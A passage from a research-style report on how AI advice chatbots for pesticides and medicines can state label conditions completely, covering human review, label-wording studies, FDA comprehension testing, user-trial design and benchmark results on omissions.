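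Reviewers may also come to approve drafts by habit. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes some of the strongest evidence, a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did even worse with wrong suggestions. The farmer in Chuzhou had similarly come to follow his chatbot because its earlier answers had been good.

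*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect in a trial where 30 pharmacists compared photos of filled prescriptions with reference images. Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81.2 percent of the wrong pills. When an AI wrongly approved the pills, they still rejected 76.7 percent, or 83.3 percent if the display also showed how certain the AI was. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the two displays differ by just two correct decisions, 23 versus 25 out of 30. The AI was also wrong in about a fifth of the tasks, which probably kept the pharmacists alert. Correct AI warnings had a clearer benefit, raising the rejection rate to between 92 and 96 percent.

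A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is checking drafts well. The Ghanaian officers accepted 86 percent of the drafts, which could mean that the drafts were good, that the officers overlooked problems, or some of both. In the survey, 47 percent of officers agreed that they had noticed mistakes by the AI, which Li and colleagues misread as mistakes in nearly half of the cases. Of the 36 farmers surveyed, 34 agreed that they trusted advice more when an officer had verified it. If the officer only glanced at the draft, that extra trust makes a missing condition more dangerous.

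Automatic blocking isn't subject to fatigue, and users can't dismiss it as easily as a warning. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three wards of an English hospital override 69 percent of 199 alerts. By contrast, *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat a blocked test, and did so in only 3 percent of cases. Alerts that interrupt work can delay treatment, according to the same paper. A wrongly blocked answer can likewise delay help for a farmer whose crop is being eaten.

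Some arithmetic shows how the two methods could work together. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts lack a required condition. A reviewer notices 30 percent of these omissions, and each review takes five minutes. Software that compares drafts with a record catches 90 percent of the omissions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the good drafts.

| Method | Drafts a person reads | Hours of review | Omissions that reach users |
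|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 83 | 35 |
| Software blocks, nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 5, but 19 good answers withheld |
| Software blocks, reviewer handles the blocked drafts | 64 | 5 | 5 |

The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the reviewer resolves every blocked draft correctly. Resolving a blocked draft is easier than an open-ended review because the software can name the missing condition. The software's advantage depends on a good record, because comparing a draft with the record can't reveal a condition that the record lacks.

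Automatic blocking is therefore the better choice for anything the record covers, such as rates, intervals and yearly totals. People are more useful where the record doesn't contain the answer, for example when a label is ambiguous or the photo may show a different pest. Each of these cases should come to them with a specific question. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors accepted 93.3 percent of an AI's messages to simulated patients, with or without edits, but they wanted more freedom to contact the patient directly. An officer who doubts that the crop is sesame likewise needs to be free to call the farmer.

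If the reviewer's screen shows a finished answer and an "approve" button, agreeing takes less effort than checking. Developers can leave the doubtful value blank and have the reviewer enter it from the label. They can also add a few test drafts with known omissions to the review queue, without ever sending them to users, and count how many omissions the reviewer finds. If an answer has to wait for a person, the system can tell the farmer when to expect it and offer advice that involves no chemicals, but it should not show the rate until the review is done.

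## Presenting conditions so that people follow them

An answer can pass every check and still lead to a mistake, because a person has to read it, remember it and measure the right amount when they use the product. Researchers have studied this step mainly with medicine labels. Most of their experiments did not involve a chatbot, but the findings are a reasonable starting point for wording chatbot answers, which are also short texts about how to use a product.

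### Reading an instruction and carrying it out

In 2003 and 2004, researchers showed five labelled prescription bottles to 395 patients at clinics in medically underserved US communities and asked how they would take each medicine. Patients rarely failed to find the instruction, but they got 374 of the 1,975 answers (19 percent) wrong. About half of the errors concerned the dose, and more than a quarter concerned how often to take the medicine.

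The researchers also asked patients who had explained one label correctly to count out a day's tablets. Among patients with low literacy, 71 percent could state the instruction to take two tablets twice daily, but only 35 percent could show how many tablets that meant. Asking "Is that clear?" is therefore a poor way for an advice system to check understanding. It is better to include the daily total, as in "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 in the evening. That makes 4 a day." For the tomato grower, the system would give the amount for her plot as well as the rate per acre.

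Several of the same researchers tested the warning stickers that pharmacies put on bottles. *Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels* (Davis, Wolf and colleagues, 2006) found that patients at every literacy level understood one-step warnings better than multi-step ones.

Another sensible rule is to put the limit in the same sentence as the action, because people remember and forward single sentences. If a grower texts "Spray at most 1.5 pints per acre" to a farmhand, the message includes the limit. If the answer reads "Spray 1.5 pints per acre. This is the maximum," she may send only the first sentence. None of the experiments described here compared these two versions, so the rule is an extrapolation. The sticker result limits how far developers can take it, but the two are compatible if each sentence contains one action and its own limit. The sample tomato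 answer in the section on writing instructions doesn't meet that condition, because one sentence covers both keeping people out of the field and waiting to pick.

### Times of day and intervals

A later experiment tested ten instructions on 359 adults at clinics in Shreveport, Chicago and New York. How many people understood an instruction depended heavily on how it expressed time:

| Wording | Understood correctly |
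|---|---|
| Parts of the day ("in the morning") | 89% |
| Clock times | 77% |
| Times per day ("twice daily") | 61% |
| Hourly intervals | 53% |

In another experiment, with 500 patients, participants were 33 percent more likely to understand instructions that named morning, noon, evening or bedtime than the usual kind, such as "twice daily."

People in these studies described how they would take medicines prescribed to someone else. Wolf, Davis and colleagues, in *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, tested the wording on patients' own medicines. They randomly assigned 845 people with diabetes or high blood pressure in northern Virginia to a standard label or a new one. The new label named parts of the day, used larger type and more white space, and included a small dose chart. Patients then reported how many pills of each medicine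 they took at a time, at what hours, and how many in a day.

| Measure | New label | Standard label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole regimen correct at the start | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| Whole regimen correct after nine months | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| Followed the regimen for nine months, by pill count | 33.8% | 28.0% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant, so the new label improved people's knowledge modestly and may not have changed what they took. Many patients had dropped out by then, including more than half of the English speakers. Because the label changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much the wording contributed.

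Two smaller studies are less encouraging. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, describes a pilot trial in which 76 hospital patients did not do significantly better with time-of-day labels. In *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats*, 60 consumers found and understood the dosage on labels for fictitious medicines satisfactorily in every format. The wording "twice daily" may mainly be a problem for people who read poorly or take many medicines.

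Parts of the day also don't suit every condition. Evening and bedtime may be three hours apart, too close for a painkiller that requires at least six hours between doses. But people understood wording like the label's "every six hours" worst. If the system has a record of when the last dose was taken, it can calculate the limit and say, "You took 2 tablets at 2 p.m. Do not take more before 8 p.m."

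The same approach works for waiting times on pesticide labels, but the answer should include both the rule and the date in case spraying is delayed: "Wait five days after spraying. If you spray on Monday, do not pick before Saturday." If the answer gives only "Saturday" and rain delays the spraying until Wednesday, the grower will pick after only three days. The advice to give calculated times and dates is extrapolated from the medicine experiments.

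### Units and measuring tools

For liquids, the unit in the instruction affects which measuring tool people choose. In *Effect of Medication Label Units of Measure on Parent Choice*, Yin, Parker and colleagues randomly assigned labels with different units to parents of children aged eight or under at clinics in New York, California and Atlanta. They showed the parents photographs of seven tools and asked which would give the correct amount. Of the parents whose label mentioned teaspoons, 27.7 percent chose a kitchen spoon, compared with 8.3 percent of those whose label gave only millilitres.

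Adding millilitres to a "teaspoon" label barely helped. Compared with a millilitre-only label, the odds of choosing a kitchen spoon were 5.3 times as high with "teaspoon" alone and 4.7 times as high with both units, and those two results did not differ significantly. The parents were choosing from a card for a hypothetical child, and kitchen spoons came first on the card, which may have led more parents to choose them with every label.

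Parents in the same research project also measured nine doses each. *Liquid medication errors and dosing tools* (Yin, Parker and Sanders, 2016) reports that about 84 percent made at least one error and 21 percent measured more than double the dose at least once. An earlier study, *Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors* (Yin, Dreyer and Ugboaja, 2014), found half as many errors among parents with millilitre-only instructions as among those using spoon units. In a third study, a randomized trial with 491 parents, 83.5 percent made an error. The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors, reports that the trial's main lesson was to match the tool to the size of the dose.

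These results support having developers give amounts in only one unit, the one marked on the user's measuring tool. The system therefore has to find out which tool the user has. In *Can use of pictograms reduce liquid medication administration errors by mothers?*, a study of 310 mothers in India, 39 percent chose a measuring cup, the most popular tool, and the most common reason for choosing a tool was ease of use.

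Applying the rule to pesticides is an extrapolation, but the arithmetic is the same. The grower in the previous section could use at most 1 pint per acre, which is 0.367 fluid ounces for her 1,000 square feet. Few people own anything that measures 0.367 fluid ounces. Rounded down, that is 10.8 millilitres. If she has a syringe marked in whole millilitres and keeps it only for pesticides, the answer should give 10 millilitres. Adding "about two teaspoons" could lead her to use a kitchen spoon.

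### Pictures and pesticide labels

Pictures can help or hurt, depending on what they show. In the 491-parent trial, pictures of the dose reduced large overdoses. In an experiment with warning stickers, adding icons to simplified text helped people with limited literacy. But in the 500-patient experiment, adding a chart of dose times to the new wording lowered the share of correct answers by 7 percent, perhaps because patients then had two things to interpret. Developers therefore need to test each picture with users before adding it to an answer.

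In the late 1990s, EPA's Consumer Labeling Initiative asked people how they read labels on household pesticides and cleaning products. The project encouraged plainer vocabulary, such as "First Aid" in place of "Statement of Practical Treatment". But people don't always act on plain words and pictures. After EPA added both to fogger labels, illness from using too many cans fell, while illness from staying inside did not.

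Farm labels often use pictograms, such as a pair of gloves or boots, for workers who cannot read the text. A pictogram can remind a worker to wear gloves, but a limit such as "no more than 4 pints per acre a year" is hard to draw, so numerical limits still need written or spoken words.

### Speech, text messages and translation

When a phone reads an answer aloud, the listener can't see the layout or look back at a number, and "fifteen" sounds like "fifty". A spoken answer needs to be shorter than a written one and to repeat each number as digits ("fifteen, one five"). The system can then ask the listener to say how much they will use and when they will harvest, which is a better test than asking whether they understood. It should also send a written copy.

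A standard text message holds 160 characters, or only 70 in scripts such as Bengali. The sample tomato answer is 290 characters long, and its first 160 happen to end after "do not pick for five days." If a phone service cut the message there, the grower would lose the seven-day interval and the yearly limit and see nothing wrong. If the answer has to be split, each part should carry the product's name and a count such as "1 of 2", and the amount should come last, so that nobody receives it without its limits.

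Translation can change an instruction even when every word looks right. A Spanish speaker may read the English word "once" as the Spanish word for eleven, so it is safer to write the number as a digit. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes time-of-day instructions with translations into five languages in *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*. An advice system can similarly have people translate each template once and software insert the numbers, so that no model has to retranslate the limits for each user.

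Even a carefully translated label may not work as well as the original. Three bilingual translators prepared the Spanish labels in Wolf and colleagues' trial, but the improvement in correct use was statistically significant only among English speakers. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap widely, so the labels may have worked equally well in both languages. Developers should still test each language version with people who speak that language.

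### Order, and how well each rule is supported

People may stop reading once they have the amount, so a condition that rules out use should come first: "Do not give this if your child has had another medicine with acetaminophen today." The evidence for this order is weak, since the FDA's study for the Drug Facts panel found no significant preference between warnings first and directions first. If the system has already asked about other medicines, it can leave out the acetaminophen warning.

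| Rule for wording an answer | Tested on medicine labels? | What remains extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Name parts of the day instead of "twice daily" | Yes, with a modest effect in real use | Whether it helps in chat |
| Calculate the time or date when a wait ends | Partly, since clock times did better than intervals | Dates, and all pesticide uses |
| Use one unit that matches the tool | Yes, in experiments with parents | Pesticides |
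| Give one step per sentence | Yes, for warning stickers | Longer answers |
| Put the limit in the same sentence as the action | No | The whole rule |
| Put disqualifying conditions first | Tested once, no clear preference | The whole rule |

### How FDA tests a label with people

Developers can settle these questions by testing. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how to test whether ordinary people understand a nonprescription label. The company first lists the messages that matter most to a user's safety. Before the study, it sets a target for each message, such as 90 percent of participants understanding it, with higher targets where a misunderstanding would be more dangerous.

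The label passes only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval reaches the target. A result of exactly 90 percent therefore fails a 90 percent target, because the true figure could be lower.

Participants should represent the range of people who might use the drug, including an adequate number who read poorly. Companies have to measure reading ability with a short test, because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute. Participants may look at the label while they answer, as they could at home.

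Much of the guidance is about avoiding bad questions. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question such as "Is it okay for John to take this?" has a 50 percent chance of being right, so the interviewer should also ask why. A multiple-choice list should not include "talk to a doctor", because people choose it when they don't know the answer. In a study of an advice system, they would be just as tempted to choose "check the label".

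The guidance also warns that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior". To measure behavior, companies run actual-use studies, in which people buy the product and use it at home with only the label to guide them. Pink Sheet's *FDA Sets Outcomes Benchmarks For Actual Use Trials* reports that FDA gives companies benchmarks for these studies in advance too. The benchmarks can be hard to meet, as Pfizer found in its trial of nonprescription Lipitor, which had 1,200 participants according to Citeline's *Light Still On For Switches After Pfizer Pulls Plug On OTC Lipitor*.

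### The naloxone label

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the person giving it may be reading the directions for the first time after a friend has stopped breathing. Manufacturers had told FDA that the required consumer studies were a barrier to seeking approval for nonprescription sale, so the agency wrote a model label itself and hired contractors to test it. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes the result.

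In 2018, interviewers gave the label to 710 people: 430 who used opioids or were friends or relatives of people who did, 140 teenagers, and 140 other adults. A third of the participants had low literacy. Each person read the label and described how they would use the product on a friend. The interviewer then asked about hypothetical overdoses.

FDA had set eight primary targets. These are the results for four of them:

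| Message | Target for the lower bound | Result (95% confidence interval) | Normal literacy | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0–97.1) | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| Give a dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9–99.0) | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9–92.4) | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| All three steps | 85% | 81.1% (78.0–83.9) | 87.9% | 67.5% |

The last two missed their targets, while the other six primary messages met theirs. For "call 911", 641 people answered correctly, short of the about 655 needed. Of the 69 who were wrong, 25 never mentioned calling, and the other 44 would have called only after waiting to see whether the dose worked. A count of correct steps would hide the second group's mistake, because they knew to call but got the timing wrong.

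Fewer people also got the whole combination right than the separate results suggest. Failures on the three steps add up to 112, but 134 people failed the combination, partly because doing the steps in the wrong order also counted as a failure. A test of an advice system should therefore report how many people got everything right, as well as the score for each condition.

FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers noted that the scoring had been strict and that some of the 69 mentioned calling 911 later in the interview. They recommended trying other wording for that step, but allowed companies to use the tested version if nothing did better. With overdose deaths rising, rejecting the label could also have killed people. But once the results are known, there are usually reasons to accept a label that narrowly misses its target. Developers judging their own product will find those reasons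 especially persuasive, so an outside reviewer should decide.

Scoring choices also mattered in the other direction. For "use for treatment of opioid overdose", 96.5 percent of the answers were correct or acceptable, but only 60.1 percent were strictly correct. According to FDA, when a company later applied to sell naloxone without a prescription, it submitted a simulated-use study along with the tested label.

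### What trials of chatbots have measured

In the nearest equivalent for chatbots, a British trial by Bean and colleagues, people using a language model did no better than a control group at identifying an illness or choosing the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases. Adam Mahdi, who co-wrote the study, argued in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

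Participants in that trial decided what they would do in a written scenario and didn't measure out a dose. No published trial seems to have had people prepare a medicine or a pesticide on a chatbot's advice. The models were also out of date by publication. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the tested model and its current models were significantly better at health questions. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that people now use the answers correctly.

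### A user trial for an advice system

FDA's design needs few changes to test a chatbot. Take a garden insecticide for tomatoes with a maximum dose, a five-day wait before harvest and at most three applications a year. A trial could look like this:

| Part of the trial | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Participants | 800 home gardeners, at least 30 percent with low literacy |
| Groups | Half get the container with its label, half get the container and the advice system, at random |
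| Scenarios | A bed to treat, a harvest planned in two days, peppers in the next row, three sprays already this year |
| Task | Measure coloured water from the container, mark the first picking day on a calendar, or decline to spray |
| Primary conditions | Right crop, dose within the maximum, full wait before harvest, no fourth spray |
| Pass mark | Lower bound of 90 percent for each condition, and 75 percent for all four together |

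The combined mark is lower because errors add up. If 95 percent of people meet each condition and their errors are independent, only 81 percent meet all four. With 400 people using the system, at least 372 (93 percent) must meet a condition for the lower bound to reach 90 percent.

Participants should get the facts as they would at home, from a photograph of the bed, a tape measure and a calendar. If they receive a written description, they can paste it into the chat, and the trial will not capture which facts real users leave out. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on questions about nonprescription doses, could provide scenarios for a medicine version of the trial.

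Both groups need the container because real users have one. Comparing the groups shows whether the system improves on the label alone, which the pass mark does not. Suppose 88 percent of people with the advice system wait long enough before picking, against 80 percent with the label alone. The system misses the 90 percent mark but still improves the result by 8 points, give or take 5. If the figures are 93 percent with the system and 96 percent with the label alone, the system passes but may be making things worse. With 400 people per group, that 3-point difference could be due to chance, so a trial meant to rule out small harms would have to be several times larger.

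Saved conversations let the researchers sort failures by whether the system left out the condition, the gardener left out a fact, or the gardener read the condition and ignored it. Better wording can help mainly with the third kind. People who score the measured amounts and calendars should not know which group a participant was in.

A printed label stays the same after its test, but a chatbot's answers vary between users and change whenever the developer updates the model. Another advantage of templates is that most of the trial's result still applies after an update, because software fills in the same fixed sentence that developers tested. If the model writes freely, developers need to repeat at least a small version of the trial after each update.

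The last stage is an actual-use study over a season, with gardeners using products they would have bought anyway. Researchers shouldn't rely on what the gardeners report. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, 82.5 percent of patients reported following their regimen at nine months, but only 30.8 percent had followed it according to pill counts. For a pesticide, researchers can weigh the container before and after each spray and have gardeners send dated photographs of the first tomatoes they pick. If a photograph or weight shows a dangerous mistake, researchers have to warn the gardener, even though this changes the behaviour they are trying to measure.

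## Measuring whether answers keep the conditions

A trial with gardeners can take a whole season. Between trials, developers can ask the system a few hundred questions and count how often its answers keep each condition. This test is quick enough to repeat after every update, but it doesn't show what people do with the answers.

### What to count

The condition record for the invented tomato insecticide has eight entries. If all eight are required, an evaluator can check every answer that contains a rate and calculate these measures:

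| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Condition recall | Required conditions stated correctly, divided by all required conditions |
| Wrong conditions | Stated conditions that contradict the label, per answer |
| Critical omissions | Missing conditions whose breach can cause serious harm, per answer |
| Complete answers | Share of answers that state every required condition correctly |

If the label requires a five-day wait before harvest, an answer that gives three days lowers recall and adds a wrong condition. An answer that gives 14 days is also wrong, but a grower who follows it breaks no rule, so evaluators should count overly strict values separately.

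A system that never gave a rate would never omit a condition, so evaluators also need to count how often it withholds an answer it should have given. Li and colleagues dealt with this in Ghana by scoring compliance with the rules separately from usefulness.

Systems with the same average recall can differ greatly in safety. Suppose three systems each give 100 answers that should contain eight conditions apiece, and each system omits 24 of the 800. Of the eight conditions, only the pre-harvest and restricted-entry intervals are critical.

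| What the system loses | Condition recall | Complete answers | Critical omissions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance from water, in 24 answers | 97% | 76% | 0 |
| All eight conditions, in 3 answers | 97% | 97% | 6 |
| The restricted-entry interval, in 24 answers | 97% | 76% | 24 |

If an answer has to include eight conditions, and a system keeps each one 97 percent of the time with independent errors, 78 percent of its answers are complete (0.97 to the eighth power). For 95 percent of its answers to be complete, the system has to keep each condition 99.4 percent of the time.

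*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods, describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which averaging scores across criteria hid serious failures. Models did well on administrative and communication criteria but often left out urgent actions and warnings against a treatment. The review recommends that a critical omission cap the whole answer's score, however well the answer does on other criteria. For label instructions, the simplest cap is to fail any answer with a critical omission.

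### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system gives 300 answers without a critical omission. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. A clean test of 300 answers therefore cannot rule out a rate just under 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. As a shortcut, evaluators can divide 3 by the number of answers:

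| Answers without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

At a rate of 1 percent, a service that gives 100,000 answers a year would leave out a critical condition 1,000 times. One failure among the 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

This arithmetic holds only if the questions are independent and resemble the ones users ask. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to a test of ten questions than of three hundred. Finding no errors in answers about tomatoes is also little evidence that answers about foggers keep their conditions.

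### KrishokChat

Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026), in *KrishokChat*, describe a Bengali benchmark that compares the chemicals and doses in a model's advice with official publications. Published in June 2026, it has 85,979 questions based on 284 publications from 13 institutions, divided into four tracks:

| Track | Questions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 28,993 | Farming facts that involve no chemicals |
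| Treatment | 11,224 | Advice on pests, diseases, weeds and fertiliser |
| Safety | 20,112 | Refusing an unsafe request, or asking for a missing fact |
| Tables | 25,650 | Finding and combining values in official tables |

Many of these questions are rewordings in six dialects. The treatment track, for example, comes from 1,440 basic questions about 593 passages. A separate set of 1,000 questions came from Facebook groups, a farming website and interviews with farmers.

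About two thirds of the treatment questions have reference answers that name a chemical. For these, the researchers listed each chemical with its dose and unit as they appear in the source passage. Software extracts the chemicals from a model's answer, converts different names for the same substance into one, and compares the result with the list. An answer is "correct" only if the chemical, dose and unit all match. Otherwise it counts as an omission or as a hallucination, meaning it contains something the source does not support.

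The researchers tested five existing models and their own KrishokChat-4B, a small Gemma 4 model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions. Each model answered the treatment questions once from memory and once with the right passage supplied. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two verdicts.

| Model | Correct, from memory | Correct, with passage | Unsupported, from memory | Unsupported, with passage | Neither, with passage |
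|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 44% | 52% | 15.9% | 4.9% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 39% | 54% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 50% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 43% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 36% | 35% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 41% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 54% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12% | 31% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 64% |

Even when given the right passage, the models included unsupported chemical content in 4.05 to 7.00 percent of their answers. The lower figure is 14 of 346 answers. The higher figure, for GPT-OSS-120B, fits 17 of 243, which suggests that it answered fewer questions. These counts are too small to rank the models reliably on this measure.

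Qwen and LLaMA made the fewest unsupported statements when answering from memory because they often recommended no treatment. When given the passage, they gave more correct answers but also more unsupported ones. A low rate of wrong statements can therefore mean that a model rarely recommends a treatment, so evaluators need to measure recall too.

The last column overstates the omissions, because an answer can fail the exact match by naming the active ingredient instead of the product. After a second round of training, KrishokChat-4B's share of correct answers from memory fell from 36 percent to zero, yet its answers still included 45 percent of the expected chemicals. On this looser measure, answers produced with the passage included between 41 and 80 percent of the expected chemicals, depending on the model.

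The matching also ignores every condition other than dose. KrishokTech's verifier checked for invented pre-harvest intervals, but in KrishokChat an answer with the right chemical, dose and unit counts as correct even if it omits the pre-harvest interval and the number of sprays allowed. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure condition recall, though developers could add the other conditions to its list of chemicals and doses.

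The safety results are worse. The model should have refused 51 of the 323 test questions and asked for a missing fact, such as the crop, in the other 272. The existing models responded correctly 3 to 24 percent of the time, and KrishokChat-4B did so only once. Reza and colleagues suggest that training on examples that always contain an answer taught the model always to answer. That is plausible, but they compared KrishokChat-4B with other models, not with the same model before fine-tuning, so the size of the effect is unknown. Developers should run such a test before and after fine-tuning a model.

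None of the six was a leading model by late 2026, so current ones probably do better.

### Whether wrong doses are worse than omissions

Reza and colleagues argue that unsupported content matters because wrong doses are more likely than omissions to cause harm in the field, but they offer no misuse data to support this. With the passage supplied, answers in the "neither" column were 6 to 12 times as common as unsupported ones. If all the "neither" answers were omissions, a wrong dose would have to do at least 6 to 12 times as much harm on average as an omission for wrong doses to cause more harm in total. Formatting mismatches reduce that ratio by an unknown amount.

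The misuse data give the claim some support for medicines. Incorrect doses, not counting accidental double doses, accounted for 31 percent of the deaths after errors that led to hospital admission. The data give it less support for pesticides. More fogger illnesses came from staying inside or returning early than from using too many cans, and the main known factors in drift accidents did not concern the dose. The sesame farmer in Chuzhou seems to have lost his crop because the product was wrong for sesame at any dose.

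These data record what people did but not what they had read. Someone who takes too many tablets may have seen a wrong maximum or none at all, so an overdose can result from an omission. Others, including Digital Green's researchers and the review of scoring methods, rank omissions as worse than errors, and the review describes them as both more common and clinically more dangerous. Evaluators can avoid having to choose a general ranking by rating the severity of each condition and applying the same rating whether the answer leaves it out or gets it wrong.

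### Tests of farm advice

GROW had four weed scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that draws on material from university advisory services. The scientists rated each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT got 60 percent of the possible points, and the others got 51 to 56 percent. On questions about herbicide labels, the three commercial chatbots got 19 to 33 percent and ExtensionBot got 43 percent. A score of 33 percent equals an average rating of "fair".

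The low scores came mainly from incomplete answers. When asked whether clethodim, a grass weedkiller, can be used in alfalfa, all four chatbots correctly answered yes. But they left out important details, such as that some grasses survive it or that mixing it with certain other products makes it less effective. The scientists also noted that no chatbot told the user to read the label, so they may have marked answers down for lacking this general reminder as well as for missing conditions.

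GROW gives neither a date nor model versions. DeepSeek's chatbot became widely known in January 2025, so the test is probably from that year or later. The test was also so small that, if six of its 24 questions were about labels, raising one rating by one point would raise the label score by almost 6 percentage points.

Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes an informal review that put ten questions about growing cucumbers, including some on choosing pesticides, to eight AI tools. Gemini's free version and Grok 3 did relatively well, while some others gave incomplete or potentially harmful answers for local conditions. The article gives no scores, so readers can't tell how many answers were harmful or why. It recommends Tilva, Penn State's own tool, which the reviewer helps to improve.

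AI AgriBench is much larger, and its results are more favourable. Its 416 questions come from the publications of university advisory services. According to the January 2026 announcement, the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, more than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly a thousand candidate questions and answers. The models tested included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.1. Several systems scored above 95 percent for accuracy, and the top performers also scored around 90 percent for completeness. Adding a search of agricultural documents did not significantly affect accuracy.

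The definition of completeness includes the caveats and conditions that a farmer needs to act safely, so it seems well suited to label conditions. But the current version excludes the choice of products such as pesticides, and a separate safety score is only planned. The reference answers are also limited, because GPT-4o mini wrote them using only a passage and a summary of the document it came from. If a passage on when to spray a fungicide doesn't mention the wait before harvest, the reference answer probably doesn't either, unless a reviewer added it, and a system can get full marks without mentioning it.

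The results are compatible because a model can answer many farming questions correctly and still leave out what a particular label requires. Newer models and different graders may also explain part of the gap. Scientists rated GROW's answers, while AI AgriBench used three AI models to grade.

A third approach is to ask the model about the rules directly. One question in a set from the Extension Foundation is what happens if a pesticide application doesn't follow the label. This question tests whether a model plays down the consequences, but a model can explain them correctly and then recommend an application rate without mentioning the required wait before harvest.

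### Tests of medicine information

The difference between accuracy and completeness is clearest in a study of cancer drugs that patients take at home. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked two chatbots about precautions, storage, side effects and interactions for 20 drugs. They compared the answers with fact sheets that a German clinic uses for its patients.

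| Chatbot | Median accuracy | Median completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, based on GPT-4 | 100% | 61.1% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 73.8% |

For both chatbots, the answers about precautions were the most accurate and the least complete, so they would have scored best on a check for wrong statements. They contained more statements than the fact sheets, with a median of 5.0 for Copilot and 4.3 for Gemini, compared with 4.0 in the fact sheets. The chatbots had therefore left out some of the clinic's points and included other points instead. The study gave every statement equal weight and doesn't show how many of the missing ones were critical.

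In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025) looked for critical omissions in advice on medicines in pregnancy. They asked ChatGPT about each of 87 nonprescription medicines and compared the answers with a reference work for doctors. The median safety score was 5 out of 5, but eight answers (9 percent) omitted situations in which a woman should avoid the medicine. The answer on acetaminophen, for example, left out a possible risk to the baby's circulation late in pregnancy. With only 87 answers, the true rate of such omissions could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent.

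All these models are outdated. The cancer-drug answers date from June 2024, and ChatGPT-3.5 is even older. Much of the published evidence also comes from outdated models. Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, found 14 studies published up to January 2025, eight of which tested ChatGPT-3.5.

Tests on somewhat newer models still found omissions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, neither GPT-5 Auto nor Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the study's 90 percent mark for completeness on questions from health professionals. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on diabetic nerve pain, and each gave at least one answer that met a harm threshold set in advance.

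*IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions in medical answers from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm of a risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while four of the five other models scored 0.2 or less. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several urgent scenarios where others did worse, so a single average for each model would hide the situations in which it is dangerous.

No published test seems to have measured how often the leading models of late 2026 keep label conditions. Developers have to run their own.

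### Repeated runs

A system's first answer to a question may not be representative. One of GROW's testers found that the chatbots often gave different answers when he repeated a question. The cancer-drug study asked each question three times, and Gemini answered four of the 80 questions in some runs but refused them in others.

If a system drops a condition in one run out of five, a single run has only a 20 percent chance of revealing the omission. Five runs have a 67 percent chance, and ten have an 89 percent chance. Evaluators should report how many questions had a critical omission in at least one run, as well as the average score, because a system can score well on average while omitting a condition for one user in five.

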